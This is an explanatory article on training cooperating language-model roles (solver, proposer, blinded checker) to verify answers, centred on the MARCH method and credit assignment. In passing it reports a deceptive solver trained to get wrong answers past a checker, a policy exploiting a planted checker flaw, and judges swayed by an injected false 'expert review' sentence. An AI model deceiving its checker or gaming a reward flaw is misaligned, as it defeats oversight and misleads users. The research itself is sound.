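# Using cooperating trained agents with asymmetric information to verify language model outputs

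## What does it mean to verify an answer with agents that see different things?

Given a prompt, a language model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text (a token), picks one, appends it and repeats. This procedure doesn't check whether the resulting text is true, so people who rely on such models often add a verification step, in which another model, or the same model under a new prompt, reads the answer and judges whether it is correct. Verification with asymmetric information is a variant that splits the work among several roles and gives each role only part of the available material. For example, one role might write an answer while another tests it without reading it. Researchers usually train the roles by reinforcement learning, and often a single model plays all of them.

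Verifying agents are given different information because a model that can see an answer tends to accept it. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency in *Verification Mirage*, using questions about medical images. Six models answered questions from five datasets, and then each model judged its own answers in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers, an error called a false pass. When the researchers swapped wrong answers among the models and hid which model had written them, all six were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors.

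Medical images are a hard case, and the same models did better on general images, but the pattern also appears in text. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high school students, and its model-based checkers recognised more than 96% of the valid outputs but fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that checkers lean towards accepting wrong solutions from themselves or from their own model family. Not all checkers are so lenient, and in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) mention a mathematics checker that wrongly accepted only 2.0% of incorrect responses but rejected 39.2% of the correct ones.

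A checker may pass a wrong answer for two reasons, which are easy to confuse. Seeing the answer may bias the checker towards it, or the checker may have the same gaps as the solver and would have made the same mistake without seeing the answer.

A suggested verdict can sway a judge even when the judge has tools to check the work. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied judges that could run code and query databases. They added one false sentence to the prompt, saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached a particular verdict. That sentence overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge had previously got right. In one case the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had migrated, then failed the run anyway. However, the sentence gave a reviewer's opinion rather than a solver's answer, and on four of the five datasets it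 did more damage when it pushed towards failure. The experiment therefore shows that judges defer to a suggested verdict, which isn't quite the same as a habit of approving.

Evidence also supports the other explanation, that the checker lacks the knowledge to get the answer right. When Jin and colleagues hid a wrong answer and had the model solve the problem again, it made the same error in 79.0% of cases. Hiding the answer can stop it from influencing the checker, but it can't supply the missing knowledge.

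### Documents, rewards and drift

Many of these errors are hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) lists fabrication, contradiction and unfaithfulness to source material among their forms. A common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system fetches relevant documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. The documents may provide grounding, meaning support from a source outside the model, for each claim (a single statement that someone can check by itself).

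Even with retrieval, a model can misread the documents it is given. *MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a training method from Alibaba, targets wrong figures, mixed-up dates and incorrect sums in answers whose source documents contain the right information.

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output given an input. The policy's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. One training step samples some outputs, gives each a reward and adjusts the weights to make the better-scoring outputs more probable. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward comes from an automatic check, such as comparing a final answer with an answer key or running a program against tests. The reward is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. This avoids grading each answer by hand but requires someone to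 supply the key, and there usually isn't one for a free-form answer about a stack of documents. Several designs in this field are meant to produce a checkable reward without a human-written key.

A raw reward of 1 means little by itself, since on an easy question every answer earns it. Training algorithms therefore work with the advantage: how much better an output scored than expected. One popular method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and computes

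advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model gives eight answers and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training pushes the model strongly towards the rare successes and mildly away from the failures. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing, so a role that generates training questions has to produce ones of middling difficulty.

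Training for reward can also move a model far from where it started, until it produces text that scores well but is otherwise useless. A standard way to limit this is to penalize drift. The training program keeps a frozen copy of the starting model and measures how far the new token probabilities have moved from the old ones, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of new probability to old). It is zero when the two models agree. Li and colleagues weight this penalty by 0.001, which lets the model change a good deal.

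### Roles are not the same thing as models

A role is a job that a model takes on through its prompt and the information it is allowed to see. The solver (also called the Reasoner or prover) answers the user's question or does the set task. The proposer (or Challenger) writes questions about the solver's answer or new tasks for the solver. The checker (or verifier, or Judge) tests an answer or a claim. Not every design has all three roles. Some use a few lines of ordinary code to make comparisons, and others divide the roles further. For example, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a solver that works out the solution and a translator that rewrites it in a form that is easier to check.

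With shared weights, one model plays every role and only the prompt changes, so training one role changes all of them. MARCH, for example, computes its updates only from what the solver and checker write, but its proposer changes too because it is the same network. With separate weights, each role is its own model, which means more models to store and possibly train. Some systems combine the two approaches. In *SearchMaster* (2026), one policy both proposes and solves while a separate frozen model judges, so the judge's standard stays the same as the other roles improve.

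Whether the solver and checker share weights matters, because hiding text from a role doesn't hide what is in the weights. If a model has learned a wrong drug dose from its training data, a solver and checker that both use that model will share the error, whatever their prompts leave out. Lu and colleagues found that checkers from a different model family improved a solver's results more than self-checking did, which is a point in favour of separate weights. But they tested off-the-shelf checkers that could read the answer, so the finding doesn't settle how well a trained checker that can't see the answer would do.

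### Two reasons to hide something

Information asymmetry is a deliberate difference in what the roles can see. Designers use it for two different purposes, as an invented example shows. A document states that a bridge opened in 1932.

In the first use, the solver reads the document and wrongly writes that the bridge opened in 1923. The checker receives the document and the question "In what year did the bridge open?", but nothing from the solver. It answers 1932, and the mismatch exposes the error. Hiding the solver's answer or reasoning from the checker is called blinding. The hidden information is what is being tested, and it may be wrong.

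In the second use, the proposer reads the document, writes the same question and keeps 1932 as the answer key. The solver gets the question without the document. Here the document is trusted, and hiding it keeps the task from being trivial. Evidence or a known answer that one role has and another lacks is called privileged information. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) build their method on it in *SPICE*. They argue that when the question writer and the answerer have only the same knowledge to draw on, factual errors compound and the questions grow simpler and more repetitive.

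So blinding protects a judgement from contamination, while privileged information gives a reward a reliable basis. Search self-play, which Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Search Self-play*, also relies on privileged information. Its proposer starts from a true answer and searches for material to build a hard question around it.

Two other designs fit the scheme less neatly. In a prover-verifier game, a solver learns to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow, while a deceptive version of the same solver tries to get wrong ones accepted. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) let the checker read the whole solution and describe the gap as one of capability rather than privileged information, though the checker still doesn't know which version of the solver it is facing. In peer verification, two agents each do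 a task and then review the other's work. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where tight message limits hide most of that work from the reviewer, so the asymmetry is an obstacle to checking rather than a deliberate safeguard.

| Design | What the solver sees | What the other role sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARCH (Li and colleagues) | The user's question and the documents | Proposer: only the solver's answer. Checker: the proposer's questions and the documents | The solver's answer, from the checker |
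| Search self-play (Lu and colleagues) | First the question with the proposer's documents and no search; then the question alone, with search | Proposer: the true answer and its own search results | The true answer, from the solver |
| SPICE (Liu and colleagues) | The question only | Proposer: a document, from which it takes the question and the answer | The document and the answer, from the solver |
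| Prover-verifier game (Kirchner and colleagues) | The problem and an instruction to help or to deceive | Checker: the problem and the full solution | The instruction and the true answer, from the checker |
| Peer verification (Luo and colleagues) | Its own task and its own work log | The peer, as checker: whatever the messages carry | The full work log, unless the messages carry it |

### In what sense the roles cooperate

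"Cooperation" here describes how the rewards are arranged. It implies nothing about goodwill between copies of a model.

The simplest arrangement is to give both agents the same reward. In MARCH, the solver and the checker share a score that depends on whether the checker's independent answers match the solver's claims, so neither can gain at the other's expense. The two agents in peer verification also share a score, which counts how many of their two verdicts were right. A shared reward based on agreement has a weakness, because both agents can agree on something false.

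In search self-play, the proposer and solver compete. The proposer's reward is one minus the solver's success rate, so if the solver gets two of eight attempts right, the solver averages 0.25 and the proposer earns 0.75. With this reward alone, the proposer would do best by writing questions with no correct answer. To prevent this, Lu and colleagues require the two to cooperate first. A question counts only if the solver can answer it correctly when given the documents that the proposer found.

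Other designs mix cooperation and competition. The proposer in SPICE gets the most reward when the solver succeeds half the time, so it benefits from making problems harder only up to a point. The prover-verifier game rewards the helpful solver when the checker judges accurately and the deceptive solver when the checker is fooled.

In most of these designs, at least two roles change during training, and each alters what the others learn from. Researchers call this co-evolution. The learning problem keeps changing, so a question that was hard for an earlier version of a model may be easy for a later one.

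### Checking to train and checking to filter

A checker can work at either of two stages. When the model is in use, its weights stay fixed and the checker filters its outputs. *Trust but Verify!* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) surveys many such methods, which score or rank candidate answers and keep the best. The simplest version samples answers until the checker accepts one. In their study of 37 models, Lu and colleagues measure the benefit as verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the solver's accuracy without a checker.

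In a hypothetical example, a solver is right 60% of the time, and a checker accepts 96% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones, close to the rates in *Beyond Consensus*. Of every 1,000 answers, the checker accepts 576 right ones and 300 wrong ones, so about 66% of accepted answers are correct. That is a gain of only about 6 points, even though the checker rarely rejects right answers. If it accepted only 20% of wrong answers, about 88% of accepted answers would be correct.

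During training, the checker's verdict becomes a reward that changes the model. The user may then receive answers from the trained solver with no checker running. Prover-verifier games have mainly been used for training, as Zhang and colleagues note, and MARCH also uses its checker to produce the training signal.

A false pass does more harm in a training reward than in a filter, because it makes similar bad answers more likely later instead of letting just one through. Gupta and Joshi point out that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including its mistakes. On their reading of the literature, the most important factor is whether the policy can learn to trigger those mistakes. They describe an experiment on arithmetic tasks in which researchers planted a flaw in the checker so that it could pass wrong responses containing the word "python". The model's true accuracy ended at 0.6%,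 compared with 85.6% with a sound checker.

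## How do a solver, a proposer and a blinded checker test an answer?

Li and colleagues designed MARCH for situations where nobody has an answer key. A user asks about a stack of documents and the model replies in free text. The method turns that reply into a short quiz about its own figures, then has a model take the quiz with the documents open and the reply out of sight. One round has four steps:

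1. The solver receives the user's query, written x, and a set of retrieved documents, D. It writes an answer, y.
2. The proposer receives y and writes a list of question-and-answer pairs, (q₁, a₁) up to (qₙ, aₙ). Each a is something that the solver's answer asserts.
3. The checker receives the questions and D, but neither y nor any of the a's. It returns its own answers, â₁ up to âₙ.
4. A program compares each a with the matching â.

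Li and colleagues write the model that plays all three roles as π_θ, where θ stands for its weights, and give each role its own system prompt, s:

ν_solve(· | x, D) = π_θ(· | x, D, s_solve)

ν_propose(· | y) = π_θ(· | y, s_propose)

ν_check(· | q₁…qₙ, D) = π_θ(· | q₁…qₙ, D, s_check)

Each role can see what is to the right of the vertical bar in its line. The checker is blinded to y, so y doesn't appear in the third line. The program does this by leaving y out of the checker's prompt, which requires no special mechanism inside the model.

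The proposer sees neither the documents nor the query, so it can't look up whether y is right, and its questions can only be as precise as y is. If the solver writes that "the trial" enrolled 50 patients and never names the trial, the proposer can't name it either. The checker doesn't see the query, so an accurate answer to a different question from the one the user asked would pass the test.

### Replacing the missing answer key

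The formal argument starts from an ideal case. Imagine that someone has gone through the solver's answer and written down the true value, a∗ᵢ, for every claim aᵢ. Training would then look for weights that

maximize E[ R( (a₁, a∗₁), …, (aₙ, a∗ₙ) ) ]

Here R is a scoring rule that gives its top mark only if every pair matches, and E is the average over queries and over the answers that the solver might write. Since such annotations rarely exist, Li and colleagues put the checker's answers in their place:

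maximize E[ R( (a₁, â₁), …, (aₙ, âₙ) ) ]

The new objective differs from the old one by only one symbol, but the whole method depends on that change. The new objective rewards agreement between two readings of the same documents. Agreement is a good substitute for truth only when the readings tend to make mistakes in different places.

How many errors the test catches depends on whether the solver and checker make the same mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that the solver gets 10% of its figures wrong and the checker misreads 10% of its questions. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on only 1% of claims, and a wrong claim passes only if both give the same wrong number. The test therefore catches at least 90% of the solver's errors. Now suppose the checker is still 90% accurate, but both roles misread the same things, such as a badly laid out table that the model always reads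 one column off. They then give the same wrong numbers on the same 10% of claims, and the test catches none of the errors.

The substitution can also cause a correct answer to fail, because the figures differ when the solver is right and the checker misreads. If the mistakes are independent and occur at the rates above, this happens on 9% of claims.

"True" here means "in agreement with D". If a document contains a misprint and the solver copies it, the checker will probably find the same misprint and the claim will pass. MARCH tests whether an answer is grounded in its sources and leaves checking the sources to whoever supplied them.

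### The rules in the prompts

The objective covers every factual statement in y, but Li and colleagues chose to check only numbers in their implementation. The proposer decides which numbers in the answer are "critical" and must write a question for each one.

Each reply must be a bare integer or decimal, with no percentage sign, no abbreviation such as "10k", no range and no spelled-out number. Ordinary code can then test whether two replies are equal. Deciding whether "about half the patients" agrees with "51 of 101 patients" would take another model's judgement, which would also need checking. However, exact matching can fail a solver that sensibly rounds 1,204,000 to 1.2 million if the checker returns the unrounded figure.

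The proposer must also give each question enough context that only one number can be right. The prompt's example is an invented bar exam that 50 people will take in Beijing in 2025. If the question leaves out Beijing, the checker might find a figure for the whole country and fail a correct claim.

The solver's prompt forbids outside knowledge and any inference beyond the passages. The checker is under a similar ban, and must also state its evidence, and do so before giving each number. This order lets the passage it has found shape the number, whereas giving the number first would encourage the checker to justify it afterward. However, the program compares only the numbers, so the checker isn't penalized for a wrong citation.

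The other rule is that the checker must reply "Cannot answer" when the documents don't contain the information. That reply never equals a number, so a figure that the solver made up fails even if no document contradicts it. If the checker had to give a number, it might pick the nearest one. The prompt includes a worked example to discourage this, in which the documents give the number of candidates for 2024, the questions ask about both 2024 and 2025, and the sample reply declines to answer for 2025. However, the reward doesn't distinguish between reasons for declining, so an invented figure and a badly worded question about a genuine one both count as a mismatch.

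The checker can also err by chance. The program samples the model's output with some randomness, so the checker may answer a question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. Li and colleagues describe drawing several independent checker responses for each question and taking the majority answer. If a single response is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time. The benefit is larger over several questions because one mismatch fails the whole answer. With five questions and a perfectly correct solver, the chance of passing rises from about 33% to 58%.

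Voting helps only with random errors. If the checker reads a passage correctly 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong number, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time. It is also unclear how much voting Li and colleagues used. They don't give the number of samples, and their published algorithm draws a single checker response per answer, with no vote.

### A worked case: parkinsonism in Guadeloupe

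Li and colleagues reproduce one complete round from training. The query asks for the clinical presentation of "Parkinsonism with dementia of Guadeloupe", a disorder that resembles Parkinson's disease and is unusually common on that Caribbean island. The solver receives eight documents, which read like abstracts of medical papers, and writes an answer with seven numbered features. The proposer then extracts five questions from this answer, all about patients with "Guadeloupe syndrome".

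| What the question asks for | Solver | Checker | Evidence the checker gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end of the range for hallucinations | 52 | 52 | Document 5, on patients with "PDC" |
| Upper end of the range for hallucinations | 59 | 59 | Document 3, on patients with a "PSP-like" syndrome |
| Share with dysautonomia (faulty control of functions such as blood pressure) | 50 | 50 | Document 3, on patients with "Guadeloupe syndrome" |
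| Share with cortical myoclonus (muscle jerks that start in the brain's cortex) | 89 | 89 | Document 8, on "Gd-PSP" patients |
| Share with REM sleep behaviour disorder (acting out dreams) | 78 | 78 | Document 1, on "Gd-PSP" patients |

All five pairs match, so the answer passes. MARCH ought to do this kind of work well. If the solver had swapped two digits and written that 87% of patients had the sleep disorder, a checker reading Document 1 would still have found 78, and the answer would have failed.

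However, the quiz leaves out most of the answer. Four of the seven features contain no percentages, and the proposer asked no questions about them: resistance to levodopa (the standard drug for Parkinson's disease), abnormal eye movements, the findings on brain scans, and the link with eating soursop, a tropical fruit. If the solver had contradicted the documents by writing that levodopa works well in these patients, all five figures would still have matched. The proposer also skipped claims next to figures it did ask about, such as the claim that the sleep disorder often appears years before the other symptoms.

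The proposer also skipped one number. The solver wrote that more than 50% of patients have tremor, and a bare number can't express "more than". But the proposer could have asked for the threshold, since it had got around the same rule for hallucinations by splitting a range into two questions. Whether a claim gets tested therefore depends partly on how the proposer handles it.

### Right numbers, wrong patients

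The text of Document 3 matches the abstract of *Atypical parkinsonism in Guadeloupe* (Lannuzel, Höglinger and colleagues, 2007), which examined 160 patients with parkinsonism. About a third had a syndrome resembling progressive supranuclear palsy (PSP), a related brain disease, and nearly a third had what the researchers called parkinsonism-dementia complex (PDC). Hallucinations occurred in 59% of the PSP-like group and 52% of the PDC group.

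So the solver's "52–59%" combines figures for two groups of patients, and nobody reported it as a range. It may still be a fair summary, depending on what the user meant. NCBI, a US centre for biomedical information, lists "Parkinsonism with dementia of Guadeloupe" as a disease name, and a user asking about the whole disease could reasonably want both groups covered. A user asking only about the patients with parkinsonism-dementia complex should have got 52% alone.

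The figure for dysautonomia is harder to defend. Lannuzel and colleagues report it in 50% of the PSP-like group and give no figure for the other group. The solver listed dysautonomia as a feature accompanying the dementia, and the proposer then asked about everyone with the syndrome. The checker replied that Document 3 reports dysautonomia in 50% of patients with Guadeloupe syndrome, which the abstract doesn't say. The program can't detect that the checker applied the right number to the wrong group of patients, because it checks only the number.

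The myoclonus figure was generalized in the same way. Document 8 matches the abstract of *Predominant cortical dysfunction in Guadeloupean parkinsonism* (2008), which reports electrical recordings of nine selected PSP-like patients, so 89% means eight people. The abstract describes the jerks as cortical in origin, with brain recordings confirming this in five patients. The checker, however, received the figure as the share of patients with the syndrome who have cortical myoclonus.

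For the sleep disorder, the solver stated that 78% applied to "Gd-PSP" patients. The proposer dropped that label, although it was instructed to be specific, and the checker still answered 78.

### How a question can leak the answer's framing

The checker in this case never saw the solver's answer, yet it also merged the two groups. It most likely picked this up from the questions. Blinding hides the values a₁ to aₙ, but the proposer writes its questions from y, so the questions contain any assumptions made in y.

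The proposer asked for the "lower percentage range" and then for the "upper percentage range". This wording revealed that a range existed, and because the checker received all the questions in one prompt, it had both ends to look for. It took 52 from one group of patients and 59 from the other, and explained that these were the lower and upper figures "mentioned for Guadeloupe syndrome". A neutral question would have been "What percentage of patients with Guadeloupe syndrome have hallucinations?" A checker with the documents open would have found two figures for two groups, and might have picked one, declined to answer, or calculated a combined figure (about 56%, given the group sizes). Any of these would have cast doubt on the solver's range.

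This is a single case with other possible explanations. The same model wrote and checked the answer, so it might have merged the groups regardless of how the proposer worded the question. A researcher could test this by giving the checker neutral versions of the same questions and counting how many matches disappear. Li and colleagues don't report such a test, so their results don't show how often this kind of leakage lets a bad claim through.

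More serious errors could pass in the same way. In an invented example, a document reports that 12 workers died when a bridge collapsed during construction, and the solver writes that 12 workers died in a fire there. The proposer asks, "How many workers died in the bridge fire?" A strict checker finds no fire in the document and replies "Cannot answer". A more lenient one finds the number of dead workers and returns 12, which matches the solver's figure, so the false claim about the fire passes. The error is caught only if the checker declines to answer. Its prompt includes an instruction to decline when information is missing, but none to look for false assumptions in the question.

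The proposer's two duties conflict, so better wording can't fully solve this problem. A question needs enough detail to have only one right answer, and the proposer can take that detail only from y. With too little detail, the checker may find the wrong figure and fail a correct claim, but adding detail gives the checker more of the solver's version of events. Letting the proposer read the documents would give it another source of detail, but it could then also see which claims were poorly supported, and if its reward depended on agreement, it would have a reason to avoid asking about them.

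### From a test of summaries to a training signal

Before MARCH, researchers had already developed a method ofComparing answers drawn from a text and its source, which they used to find factual errors in machine-written summaries. Such summaries often contradict their source articles. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) introduced a test called QAGS, based on the premise that if a summary is faithful, the same questions should get similar answers from the summary and its source. Durmus and colleagues proposed a similar test, FEQA, in the same year.

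The 2021 survey *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* describes three steps that the two tests share. One model writes questions about the summary whose answers are names and key phrases in it. Another model answers those questions from the source document. The test then scores how similar the two sets of answers are. The second step already has the essential feature of MARCH's checker, which is answering from the source.

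Wang and colleagues found that QAGS tracked human judgements of summaries from two news datasets substantially better than other automatic measures did. QAGS also showed which words of a summary were inconsistent with the source, and why. The survey attributes the tests' promising performance to how well the two models read, and notes that the tests take a lot of computation. Both points matter for MARCH, because it has to run its quiz on every training answer and its checker starts out no better at reading than the solver.

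QAGS and FEQA use questions about names and phrases and give partial credit for similar answers. MARCH as implemented is narrower, using only questions with numerical answers and accepting only exact matches. The larger difference is that MARCH uses the result of the comparison to train the model. It turns the result into a reward for both the solver's answer and the checker's response, and uses that reward to adjust the weights that all three roles share. QAGS and FEQA score a finished summary but do not change the model that wrote it. Li and colleagues likewise group Chain-of-Verification, a 2023 method for checking a model's answers, with methods that work on outputs while the model is in use.

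## How are several roles trained together by reinforcement learning?

Li and colleagues train MARCH on 32 queries at a time:

1. For each query, the model plays all three roles.
2. Ordinary code sets one reward for the round, which is 0 if every pair of figures matches and −1 if any pair differs.
3. The code attaches this reward to the solver's answer and, separately, to the checker's response.
4. The training algorithm estimates an advantage for every token in both texts.
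5. It adds up the resulting gradients and changes the weights.

The gradient of a token's log-probability gives the direction in which to move each weight to make that token more probable. With yₜ for the t-th token of the solver's answer, cₜ for the t-th token of the checker's response and A for a token's advantage, the update is

∇L ≈ (1 / 2|B|) Σₓ [ Σₜ A(yₜ) ∇log π_θ(yₜ) + Σₜ A(cₜ) ∇log π_θ(cₜ) − β ∇KL ]

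The outer sum runs over the |B| queries in the batch, and the 2 appears because each query supplies two texts. The last term is the drift penalty. The formula does not divide by the length of a text, so the role that writes more has more influence on the shared weights.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) computes the advantages. It trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward from the text so far, whereas GRPO compares an answer with other answers to the same question. If the critic predicts −0.7, a pass has an advantage of about +0.7 and a failure about −0.3. Training can therefore encourage good rounds even though no round earns more than zero. PPO also limits each update by clipping, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability further in the same direction once it has moved a set distance from its old value.

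Li and colleagues start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights. They make one pass through either 4,721 biomedical queries or 9,000 general ones, at most about 148 or 281 batches respectively. The training data contain queries and documents but no reference answers. For half of the general queries, the documents average more than 11,000 words, and 88% of them are irrelevant to the question.

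The formula doesn't include the proposer's text, so the proposer's questions change only as a side effect of training the other two roles, and they may improve or worsen. The drift penalty does little to prevent them from worsening because the program measures drift only on the solver's and checker's tokens.

### When the team fails, which role was at fault?

In the earlier example, the solver misread a bridge's opening year as 1923, and the checker correctly answered 1932. Under MARCH's reward, both responses get −1, so the update makes the checker's correct response less probable, even though the checker did what its designers wanted.

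*The Trace Is the State* (2026) describes credit assignment as working out how much each message was worth when a team gets only one final result. A shared reward also permits free-riding, in which an agent contributes nothing and gets the same reward as its partners. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that methods with a shared team reward don't address this directly.

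MARCH relies on averaging over many rounds. Suppose the solver gets a type of figure right 70% of the time and makes one specific mistake 10% of the time. On a one-question quiz, a checker that reads the figure correctly will average −0.3, while a checker that makes the same mistake will average −0.9. Training therefore favours the correct reading, even though it sometimes penalises a checker for correctly disagreeing with the solver. Those penalties make the training signal noisier, and the argument holds only while the solver is right more often than it makes that one mistake.

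A more direct approach is to ask what would have happened if one agent had acted differently. In the bridge example, a program could keep the solver's answer fixed and sample four more checker responses. If all four give 1932, the solver is probably at fault. If three of them give 1923, the first checker probably misread the page. This takes more computation, and it identifies the wrong role if every checker misreads the page in the same way. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), another survey, describes SHARP, a method that extends this idea to larger teams. SHARP assigns credit using Shapley values, which measure the average difference an agent makes when it joins different combinations of the others.

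*COSAC* (2026) tested assigning credit to each agent separately, on a small scale. Four copies of a 0.6-billion-weight model answered each science question in sequence, and each copy could read what the earlier ones had written. The experiment varied how much of the reward depended on individual correctness and how much on consensus. At every mixture, COSAC had the best learning curve when averaged over training, and the benefit was clearest when success depended on agreement, as it does in MARCH. However, the test used only ten questions, and at one mixture a multi-agent version of GRPO finished with a slightly higher average reward, within the margin of error.

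### One baseline or one for each role?

Even when every role gets the same team reward, the roles can have different average rewards, because some roles act more often in rounds that go badly. Imagine that a solver drafts an answer and a checker either accepts it or sends it back. After two rejections the solver writes a third draft, which goes out unchecked. Four attempts at one question might go like this:

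| Attempt | Solver turns | Checker turns | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The average over attempts is 0.75. Averaged over turns, it is 3/6 = 0.50 for the solver and 3/5 = 0.60 for the checker, because the failed attempt has more turns. Ordinary GRPO measures every turn against 0.75, and the alternative is to measure each role against its own average and spread:

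| Baseline | Advantage of a turn in a success | Advantage of a turn in the failure | Average over the role's turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, common | +0.58 | −1.73 | −0.58 |
| Checker, common | +0.58 | −1.73 | −0.35 |
| Solver, own | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Checker, own | +0.82 | −1.22 | 0 |

With the shared baseline, this batch on balance makes both roles less likely to repeat what they wrote, and the effect is stronger for the solver. Over many batches the offset should largely cancel out, but in any single batch it makes the update larger and noisier.

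Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, identify this mismatch as a key source of instability when GRPO trains several agents. They show that the average squared size of a role's gradient grows with

(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²

where μ and σ are the common mean and standard deviation, and μₖ and σₖ are those of role k over its own turns. (The full expression includes a correlation term, which they report is usually small.) In the example the factor is about 1.67 for the solver and 1.4 for the checker. It becomes exactly 1 if each role uses its own mean and standard deviation, and this is their remedy.

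They tested it on a solver–verifier loop for mathematics and on a three-role search team, in which a verifier decides whether the team needs more evidence, one role searches and another writes the answer. Accuracy averaged over 16 attempts was higher than with ordinary GRPO, by a relative 5.6% in mathematics (about 3 percentage points) and 15.2% in search (about 5 points).

Most of the gain in search came from one set-up, which used three separate 7-billion-weight models. Under ordinary GRPO, the search role's gradients spiked until the computation broke down, and the team learned to avoid searching. The team scored 28.0%, compared with 43.8% with the remedy. In the other three search set-ups, the remedy added between 1 and 2.4 points. The same model trained as a single agent scored 42.1%, so the large gain in the first set-up came mainly from preventing a failed run. In that set-up, giving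 each role its own standard deviation helped more (42.9%) than giving it its own mean (39.1%).

MARCH doesn't have this problem because its solver and checker each contribute one text per query and always receive the same reward, so their average rewards are equal. Its critic also reads each role's prompt and can make a different prediction for each. SPICE computes separate advantages for its proposer and solver, which earn different rewards.

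A baseline for each role doesn't identify which role was at fault, though. Feng and colleagues still give every role the team's result, and they list credit assignment among the problems they haven't solved.

### Credit for a set of agents

Sometimes several agents act at once and the next step depends on all their outputs together. For instance, three search agents might each send a query, and a program might merge the results before anyone reads them. *SRPO* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) treats such outputs as one decision, calling the group an active set and giving all its members the same advantage. In MARCH, several checker responses that feed a majority vote would form an active set. The solver's answer and the checker's response would not, because the checker acts only after the solver has finished.

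Their method also clips the set as a unit. For each member it computes ℓ, the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities of that member's output. With K members, the change for the whole set is

L = (ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_K) / √K

Dividing the sum by √K keeps its scale steady as the set grows. If the members' changes are independent and each has variance v, a plain sum has variance Kv, so large sets would hit the clipping limit too easily. An average has variance v/K, so the combined change in a large set would be very small. Dividing by √K keeps the variance at v. In a search test with five parallel queries, accuracy was 38.6% with the plain sum, 34.7% with the average and 40.1% with the square-root version.

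Yang and colleagues motivate their method with a case where one agent makes an early mistake, later agents repair it, and the team's success then rewards the mistake. Their method only partly solves this problem. An agent that acts alone is treated as a set of one, and its advantage still depends on the team's final result, so a repaired mistake can still earn a positive score. PROVE assigns credit more finely, turn by turn.

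Yang and colleagues report scores 0.2 points higher than Feng and colleagues' best results in mathematics and 1.8 to 3.2 points higher in search. They copied the earlier results from the published paper without rerunning the experiments, and the two teams trained their search agents on different mixtures of questions, so a difference of 0.2 points means little.

### Cooperation with separate rewards

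Another way to assign credit is to give each role a reward for its own job. *UnifiedPlayers* (Liao, Zhao and Cao, 2026) does this with three separate models that start from the same base model. The proposer writes a mathematics problem. The solver makes eight attempts at it, using Python where helpful. The checker writes four short programs that test whether an attempt is correct. It writes them from the problem and a description of the data format, without seeing the attempts.

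A fixed program then makes five damaged copies of each attempt, for example by changing a number in the code or cutting the work short and adding a wrong answer. Every test runs on every original and every copy, which makes 192 runs per problem. The three rewards all draw on these results:

- The solver earns the share of working tests that accept its attempt.
- The checker earns 0.4 times the share of originals that its test accepts, plus 0.5 times the share of damaged copies that it rejects, minus a small penalty for tests that resemble one another.
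- The proposer earns more when the solver's attempts disagree and when the checker can write tests that catch damaged copies. It loses reward for repeating earlier problems.

A test that accepts everything earns at most 0.4 and one that rejects everything earns at most 0.5, while a test that perfectly separates originals from damaged copies earns 0.9, so the checker has an incentive to tell them apart. However, the checker also loses reward for rejecting an original that is wrong, and some damaged copies are still correct, such as when the program removes an unnecessary step. The reward therefore teaches the checker to detect damage, which only partly overlaps with detecting errors.

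If three models that depend on one another's output were trained simultaneously, each might have to adapt to the others as they change. Liao and colleagues therefore update one role at a time and freeze the other two. They give the proposer 200 updates, then the solver 300, then the checker 200, and repeat the cycle three times. Each role works with the latest versions of the others. When the roles instead worked with versions from the start of each cycle, in a comparison run with the same computing budget, average scores were 1.5 points lower in mathematics and 1.7 points lower on general reasoning.

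They also froze roles for the entire run to see what each one contributed:

| Roles that learn | Mathematics (%) | General reasoning (%) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver only | 50.6 | 40.5 | 312 |
| Solver and proposer | 52.9 | 42.3 | 360 |
| Solver and checker | 53.7 | 43.3 | 384 |
| All three | 56.4 | 46.1 | 432 |

Each additional learning role helped, and the checker helped somewhat more than the proposer. These results are averages over three runs with one 4-billion-weight model. The solver-only run used 120 fewer GPU-hours, and Liao and colleagues didn't train the solver for those extra hours, so the table doesn't show whether longer solver training would have helped as much.

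### One model or several?

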